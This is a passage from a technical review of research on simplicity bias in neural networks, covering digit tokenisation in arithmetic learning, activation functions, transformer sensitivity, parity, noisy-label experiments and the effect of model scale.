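They explain this by how much a single input digit helps predict the total. A large first digit in one of the numbers makes a large total more likely, so the model can start to improve its guess from one digit alone. The units digit of the total, however, is the remainder when the sum of four random digits is divided by 10, and knowing only three of them doesn't help predict it. As with parity, learning part of the rule doesn't improve the guess. Digits below the highest one become partly predictable only to a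 model that already knows something about the carries into higher places.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained the model on correct, reversed answers but ignored errors in the thousands digit. The model then failed to learn the other three digits, and its error rates stayed near 90%, the same as guessing. So the model seems to need the easy digit to learn the hard ones, even when the easy digit comes last.

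The two studies used different numbers of terms, different ways of choosing examples and very different amounts of data (10,000 examples against a million), so we can't tell which difference matters most. But they show that how simple a step is doesn't determine how easy it is to learn by gradient descent. Reversal reduces the number of digits each step depends on, yet the steps can still be hard to learn.

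### One token or three?

A language model's tokens for numbers can be single digits or groups of digits, and the model usually uses the same tokens for input and output. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) varied the input and output tokens separately. They trained small transformers to add two numbers whose sum was at most 999, writing each number either as three digits in reverse order or as one token. The table gives the average test accuracy of the five best models of each kind.

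| Input | Output | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6 |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 |

All four versions contain the same information, but the model has to solve a different problem in each. A model that outputs digits makes three choices among ten options, while one that outputs whole numbers makes a single choice among 1,000. If the answer is 578, putting probability on 577 rather than 12 doesn't reduce the whole-number model's loss.

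The low score in the last row is mainly due to difficulty with optimisation. A shortage of examples can't explain it, because there are only 500,500 possible sums, and a full training run draws about 51 million examples from all but the 500 held out for the test.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output format causes the differences and the input format hardly matters. Their training curves support this, since models with the same output format learned in similar ways. The accuracies of the best models fit the conclusion less well. Splitting only the input into digits, while keeping outputs as whole numbers, raises accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, about as much as splitting only the output does.

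The output format also affected what the models computed internally. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the answer's digits from a model's activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. By the last layer, the classifiers could predict all three digits in models that output whole numbers, but only the first digit written in models that output one digit at a time. Their accuracy on the other two digits stayed near chance.

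When the researchers switched to the ordinary digit order, the first digit depended on carries from the others, so models that output digits had to look ahead. The second digit became readable 29% of the time with digit inputs, up from 11%, and 69% of the time with whole-number inputs, up from 12%. The best of these models still added perfectly, so reversing the digits isn't necessary when a model can train on nearly every possible sum.

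Long tokens are a bigger problem for longer numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on six-digit addition with one of two kinds of tokens. With tokens of up to three digits, a model's internal representation of numbers came to reflect their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When most six-digit numbers had their own token, the model learned nothing, probably because there are about a million such tokens and it rarely saw each one.

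### Number tokens in large language models

Large language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early versions of Llama use one token per digit, while newer versions of Llama and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. The paper also cites controlled experiments in which models were consistently better at arithmetic with single-digit tokens.

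Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that splitting numbers into three-digit tokens from the right gives higher accuracy than splitting from the left. From the left, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and 98765 becomes 987 and 65. Here 123 is a number of tens and 987 a number of hundreds, so the tokens don't line up for addition. Splitting from the right gives 1 and 234, and 98 and 765, which do line up. Both methods keep every digit, but splitting from the left makes the rule for combining tokens more complicated.

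Commas can have the same effect as splitting numbers from the right. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested six number formats and found that, for some models, one of them worked as well as plain digits or better. The other five usually lowered accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did poorly with formatted numbers.

Models split numbers in different ways, which complicates comparisons between them. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that split them differently without accounting for this, so some of the differences in mathematical ability they report may be due to encoding.

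## Does the simplicity bias hold across architectures and tasks?

The simplicity bias holds only in part across architectures and tasks. How strongly a network favours simple functions depends on its components, above all its activation function, and some tasks need more complex functions than a standard network tends to learn. Transformers also have the bias. In experiments on strings of bits, it makes them resistant to some kinds of noise but can also lead them to learn the wrong function.

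### Random networks with different components

For *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues drew random weights for MLPs with two inputs and evaluated each network on a grid of 64 × 64 points. Plotted as shades of grey, each network's outputs form a picture that looks smooth when the function is simple and busy when it is complex. The researchers scored the functions by Fourier frequency, polynomial order and Lempel-Ziv complexity, then changed the networks' components and compared the scores. The networks were untrained, so gradient descent can't explain the differences.

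Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. Networks with tanh, Gaussian (bell-shaped) or sine activations computed far more complex functions when they had more layers or larger weights. Networks with GELU or Swish, smoothed versions of ReLU, behaved almost like the ReLU networks.

The effect of weight size depends on the activation function. For any positive $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by ten makes its output ten times larger without changing its shape. With tanh, larger weights do change the shape. Between −1 and 1, $\tanh(0.1x)$ is almost a straight line, while $\tanh(10x)$ is almost a step. This is why Mingard and colleagues needed tanh to weaken the simplicity bias of their seven-bit networks.

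Other components matter as well. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the values in a layer to have mean 0 and variance 1, which removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections kept complexity near its lowest level at any depth, because they let the signal bypass the nonlinear steps. Gating, which multiplies one set of signals by another, raised complexity even in ReLU networks. Multiplication creates higher frequencies, as we can see from

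$$\sin(ax)\,\sin(bx) = \tfrac12\cos\big((a-b)x\big) - \tfrac12\cos\big((a+b)x\big).$$

Width had no effect.

Teney and colleagues showed that a network needn't favour simple functions by building one that adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies and gives every frequency the same average strength. With random weights, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can make it fit all the training points, but its predictions elsewhere are essentially random. Guess and check, which Chiang and colleagues used to find networks without gradients, also failed to produce good solutions with this network. So random weights that fit the training data generalise only if the architecture already favours suitable functions.

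Two-dimensional pictures can't show everything about an architecture. For example, they don't reveal the preferred input directions of convolutional networks.

### From untrained to trained networks

The complexity of an untrained network is a good predictor of what the same architecture learns. In one experiment, Teney and colleagues trained MLPs on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The label depended on whether the remainder when their sum was divided by $M$ was in the lower half of its range. With a smaller $M$, the label changes more often as the sum grows. A ReLU network generalised when $M$ was 10, but when $M$ was 7 or 4 it failed on new examples, even though it could fit the training data perfectly.

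Some networks with other activations solved all three versions, provided the researchers multiplied each activation's input by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for versions with a smaller $M$. This supports the idea that a network generalises best when its preferred complexity is close to the target's.

Gradient descent can still train a ReLU network to compute functions very different from the smooth ones it usually computes. The researchers trained networks to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels, then shuffled the trained weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks returned to smooth functions, while tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of their complexity. A ReLU network evidently stores fine detail in a precise arrangement of weights, which random sampling of the weights would almost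 never produce.

Starting from a complex function doesn't permanently remove the simplicity bias either. When ReLU networks that had learned high-frequency waves were then trained on smoother ones, traces of the high-frequency waves remained early in training but eventually disappeared.

Adjusting the preferred complexity also changed which of two features a network used. The researchers joined each handwritten digit to a band of a single shade, and the network had to output a number proportional to the digit. The shade indicated the same number, except in 3% of training examples, where it was random. Networks with a low preferred complexity relied on the shade as a shortcut. Networks relied on the digit most at a medium preferred complexity, and less at higher ones.

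### Activation functions learned for each task

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the activation function that best suits each dataset. They defined the function by its heights at about 50 points, typically between −5 and 5, and joined the points with straight lines. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the activation fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the heights to reduce the loss on examples that the inner loop didn't use. They could then reuse the finished activation in new networks. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

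ReLU was already close to the best activation function found for image classification, as learned activations improved accuracy only slightly on four standard image datasets. On handwritten digits, a search that started from ReLU produced a function very similar to GELU, which many current networks use. A search that started from a flat line produced a wavelet, a short oscillation, that worked about as well.

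Regression gave a different result. The networks received the same images but had to output the class number as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. ReLU networks were less accurate at this than at classification. Learned activations clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. However, this regression task is artificial because the numbers assigned to objects such as cars and frogs are arbitrary, so the correct output jumps between unrelated values. Predicting a temperature or a price may not require such jumps.

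For tables, the researchers used 16 datasets from Grinsztajn and colleagues' collection. Ordinary MLPs generally did worse than boosted trees, but those with learned activations did about as well. The best networks also learned a separate function for each column and sometimes beat the trees. These functions produced sharp boundaries at particular values of single columns, much as trees do. Treating columns separately also breaks the MLP's rotation symmetry, so complexity alone may not explain these networks' advantage. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and simple functions were best on some.

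The results on shortcuts are less encouraging. A ReLU network trained on images that joined a digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph used only the digit. With an activation function learned to reduce this reliance, the network used the photograph more, but with enough training it again relied mainly on the digit. Learning the activation function also required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know in advance which feature to favour.

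The largest gains came on algorithmic tasks. For addition modulo 27, the learned activation resembled a sine wave, and the network learned about ten times faster than with ReLU. It also showed almost no grokking, the long delay between memorising and generalising. Across 22 such tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy. An activation learned on all the tasks together gave 61.5%, and those learned on single tasks averaged 54.0% when the researchers tried each one on every task.

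These experiments are good evidence that ReLU doesn't suit every task, but weaker evidence that complexity is what matters, because on pictures of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same level of complexity.

### Different needs among image tasks

The activation smoothness that works best also differs between image tasks. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match photographs with written descriptions. In the versions built on residual networks, they replaced ReLU with an activation function that equals ReLU at $\beta = 1$ and becomes smoother as $\beta$ decreases. They then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10.

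The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the model built on ResNet-50. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are later reproductions of the test set. The last column gives accuracy on images the researchers altered slightly using PGD, a method that uses the model's gradients to compute changes meant to cause mistakes.

| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
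| 1.0 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 41.2 |
| 0.9 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 40.7 |
| 0.8 | 96.4 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 28.1 |
| 0.7 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 26.6 |

Smoother activations helped slightly on the new test sets but made the model much easier to attack. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the best average score came at $\beta = 0.9$. For ResNet-50, the average improved only because the score rose on images like the training data. The score on shifted images fell from 27.4 to 27.0.

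It is less clear whether these changes affect how simple the learned function is. Chang and colleagues measure simplicity by dividing a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image by its sensitivity to fine ones. But *Neural Redshift* warns against confusing frequencies in an image with frequencies of the function that classifies it. A linear classifier that responds only to a fine chequerboard is a simple function, yet this measure would count it as complex. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the coarse-to-fine ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as $\beta$ fell from 1 to 0.6, while a measure based on how much the output varies between images hardly changed.

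### Transformers and sensitivity

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory at each step. The researchers gave both kinds of network random weights and measured the share of single-bit flips in 20-bit strings that changed the output. A function chosen uniformly at random would give a share of about one half. When the weights were large, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to have a very low share. With the smaller weights that practitioners normally use, both had low shares, and those of transformers were somewhat lower.

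The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training, but once both had fitted every label, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the other networks'. Random labels leave the answers on new strings completely underspecified, so the difference has to come from the architecture and its training.

Low sensitivity helped when the label depended on only a few bits. With 10% of the training labels wrong, transformers generalised almost perfectly on such tasks, while LSTMs memorised the errors. But earlier work had found that LSTMs easily learn the parity of a whole string, a highly sensitive function that transformers struggle to learn.

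Attention helps explain the difficulty with parity. It computes a weighted average, so if all $n$ positions have similar weights, flipping one bit changes the average by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to turn this tiny change into a complete reversal of its output. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides by a standard deviation that may be very small, but the same division magnifies the effect of small changes in the network's parameters.

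Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this fragility is unavoidable. Suppose the outputs are 1 and −1, and we change the weights by a tiny amount in a random direction, leaving the encoding of positions alone. For a transformer that is wide enough for its depth, and for sufficiently long inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least about

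$$\frac{s(f)}{n},$$

where $s(f)$ is the function's average sensitivity. A small correction shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For parity, the bound is 1, the same change as if the output fell to 0 on every input. For majority, $s(f)$ grows only as $\sqrt n$, so the bound approaches zero. In their experiments, the loss around trained solutions became steeper for parity as the strings grew longer, but not noticeably for majority.

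This explains why gradient descent rarely finds parity even though a transformer can represent it. The result doesn't apply when a transformer can write out intermediate steps. If it writes the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two bits.

Theorems about very long inputs can also be too pessimistic. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely has some sufficiently long input on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The function that copies the first bit has no such input, because flipping that bit always changes the output. The theory therefore predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn this function, but in practice they learn it at ordinary input lengths.

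Untrained language models also produce simple output. Goldblum and colleagues first reported this, and Teney and colleagues examined it in GPT-2 in *Neural Redshift*. They gave the model random weights and one random token, had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most likely one, and averaged the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such texts. The texts were fairly repetitive. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex, as in MLPs. We would expect repetition if the model's choice of token barely depends on the preceding text, so this is probably another sign of low sensitivity.

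### Learning from noisy inputs

Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) found that low sensitivity can protect a trained model against errors in its input. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer trained on inputs with errors learns the correct rule for clean ones. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each bit with probability $p$ before giving the string to the network.

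Transformers did well when the label was the majority of three or five bits in an input of 20 to 50 bits. Among 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs trained with varied settings, the median transformer beat the best LSTM even at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits more often than LSTMs did.

But odd majorities and parities are special, because the function that gives the clean labels is also the best way to predict them from noisy inputs. For most functions, noise changes the best predictor. Suppose the label is 1 only if two bits are both 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. When the network sees two ones, the chance that both were originally ones is

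$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49,$$

so the better guess is 0. The best predictor on noisy data therefore always answers 0. It is wrong 25% of the time, while the true rule is wrong 25.5% of the time.

Noise usually makes the best predictor simpler, as it does here. Peters and colleagues proved that for a random function of many bits, the best predictor has an average sensitivity of about

$$\frac{2n}{\pi}\arctan(1-2p).$$

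This is $n/2$ without noise, $0.43n$ when $p$ is 0.1 and $0.24n$ when $p$ is 0.3.

The researchers then tested 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. The transformers generally came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs without learning the function that gave the clean labels. We can't attribute most of these failures to a simplicity bias, because any learner that minimised its error on enough noisy data would have failed in the same way.

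A more careful experiment paired the correct function with a much less sensitive "trap" function that had almost the same error on noisy inputs. The problem was therefore underspecified, and testing on clean inputs would show which function a network had learned. Transformers converged on the trap. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data. Adding a term to the loss that penalised low sensitivity meant that transformers could learn the correct function, which is good evidence that their bias towards low sensitivity had caused the failure.

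The remedy worked only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. It usually failed on the majority-of-four-bits task with 32% noise, where the simpler predictor was also much more accurate on the training distribution. That case resembles structural failure more than underspecification. Peters and colleagues add that many of their effects require more noise than natural data may contain.

### Transformers adapted to one task

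The search for better activation functions also works on transformers. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced GELU and the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, with learned curves. They trained several models that shared the same curves while adjusting the curves on held-out data, then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch.

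On eight small algorithmic tasks, the adapted transformers learned faster or more reliably than standard ones. They learned four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times faster. On some tasks where standard transformers varied greatly between random seeds, the adapted ones varied much less. Teney and colleagues take the standard transformers' variation as a sign that these tasks are underspecified and poorly matched to the standard architecture.

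Copying a sequence remained difficult. Standard transformers trained on sequences of up to 10 items failed completely on longer ones. An existing method of encoding positions helped, and adding learned curves helped more, but the problem remained unsolved. The curves were adjusted on sequences of up to 15 items, so only the results on 16 to 20 items show generalisation beyond the lengths used in the search.

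The benefits rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and many adapted transformers did worse than the standard one when the task changed. Activations had transferred well in the 2025 experiments with MLPs. The difference may arise because the 22 tasks in that study all applied an operation to two inputs, whereas the eight tasks here range from matching brackets to looking up an item in a list.

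Gains on ordinary text were small. Next-token accuracy on a collection of children's stories changed by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points across 12 model sizes. Two of the widest models gained the most, so there was no sign within this range that size makes the choice of activation irrelevant. Gains on computer code were larger when measured relative to GELU's improvement over a purely linear layer. Adapted transformers transferred much better between collections of text and code than between algorithmic tasks.

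Standard transformers seem to suit language better than arithmetic. However, the experiments used tiny models, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may vanish with more data. Faster learning also doesn't prove that the new architectures favour more complex functions, because a learned curve can change an inductive bias in other ways.

### Transformers and MLPs on noisy parity

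Paren compared transformers with MLPs on parities that were hard to find. Each input had $d$ bits, and the label was the parity of about half of them, chosen at random. In some experiments, a share of the labels was wrong. For parity, wrong labels have much the same effect as flipped input bits. With four relevant bits and a 10% chance of flipping each one, the parity of the noisy input matches the correct label

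$$\frac{1 + 0.8^4}{2} \approx 70\%$$

of the time.

With correct labels and 10,000 training steps, the MLP improved as it received more data. It reliably learned parities on 16 bits from 8,000 examples and on 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned parities on 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but it got worse with more. When every batch contained new examples, it couldn't learn parities on more than 10 bits.

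The difficulty is in finding the nine relevant bits by gradient descent, not in a lack of information. There are only 48,620 ways to choose nine bits from 18, and each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 40 examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right one.

More data also meant fewer repetitions of each example, so Paren ran a second set of experiments in which the number of training steps grew with the training set and each example appeared about 320 times. The table gives the transformer's training and test accuracy in per cent.

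| Training examples | 18 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, scaled steps | 22 bits, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 81.7 / 49.4 | 83.1 / 49.5 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 70.5 | 82.2 / 50.6 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 79.2 / 61.0 | 90.4 / 59.7 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 | 87.6 / 60.0 |
| 240,000 | not tested | 100 / 100 | 77.1 / 70.2 |

After 10,000 steps on 80,000 examples, the transformer hadn't fitted the training data, but it learned the rule perfectly when given enough steps. At 22 bits, the largest training set gave the lowest training accuracy but the highest test accuracy, so more data slowed fitting without making the final predictor worse. With 8,000 examples, both step rules give 10,000 steps, so the five-point difference between their test accuracies gives an idea of the random variation.

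When some labels were wrong, the MLP often memorised them, while the transformer was more likely to learn the parity. The MLP was better at learning large parities when few labels were wrong, especially with plenty of data. Paren concludes that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias, which helps with noise but makes complex features harder to learn.

The comparison can't establish that the architecture is the cause. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. Its learning rate was a third as large, and only the transformer used weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both techniques discourage memorisation, so they could explain some of the transformer's resistance to wrong labels. Paren chose the sizes so that both models would find the same range of tasks challenging, and doesn't present the results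 as a head-to-head evaluation.

Differences were also smaller in a test with two competing features. One was the parity of 8 bits, which predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, and the other varied in size and reliability. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature. A harder test combined five simple features, each correct 60% of the time, with one complex feature that was always correct. When every batch contained new examples, the MLP used the complex feature better than it had with 8,000 examples, while the transformer often did worse.

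### Does scale strengthen the bias?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that deep networks favour simple fits and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". They use this to help explain why different networks seem to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. *Neural Redshift*, by contrast, found that width had no effect on the complexity of random networks.

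A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units shows why width makes no difference before training. Write its output as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x + b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function and the $v_j$ are independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaged over the random weights, the product of the outputs at two inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(x)f(x')] = \mathbb{E}\,[\phi(w\cdot x+b)\,\phi(w\cdot x'+b)].$$

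These averages don't depend on the number of units, and they determine the average squared strength of every frequency. The average squared strength is therefore the same with ten units as with 10,000, provided the hidden weights have the same distribution.

The claim about scale concerns a different quantity, the complexity of the function a network computes after fitting its training data. Suppose the simplest function that fits needs 50 units. A network with 20 units can't compute it, but one with 1,000 units can, along with many other functions that fit but are more complicated. Training might therefore give the larger network a simpler function than the smaller one, even though their functions are equally simple on average before training. Whether it does depends on gradient descent as well as the architecture.

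Huh and colleagues argue that the simplicity bias grows with model size, but they measure how similar models are to each other, not how simplicity changes with size. Their score is based on how often two models agree about which inputs are most alike. Among 78 image models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models also agreed more with image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers leave open whether that is strong agreement. Models could also become more alike because they fit the data better or learn more tasks, as Huh and colleagues themselves propose. Growing similarity is therefore weak evidence of a growing simplicity bias.

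Results from trained networks don't settle whether width matters. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra width helped SGD but not guess and check, which suggests that width can matter through its effect on training. But Tsoy and Konstantinov's very wide network ended up behaving like a much smaller one.

The effect of depth is no clearer. Chang and colleagues describe the pre-trained ResNet-101 as having a stronger simplicity bias than ResNet-50, but after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, their measure ranks the two networks in the opposite order, with ratios of 0.57 and 1.59.

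Experiments that change several things at once are also hard to interpret. Paren doubled the transformer's width setting and its training steps and used 30 times as many examples, and the results on parity got worse. But the average number of passes through the data fell from 320 to about 21, so the result is little evidence about the effect of model size. A direct test would train networks of several sizes to the same loss on the same ambiguous data, then compare the complexity of the functions they learn on inputs where the possible solutions disagree.
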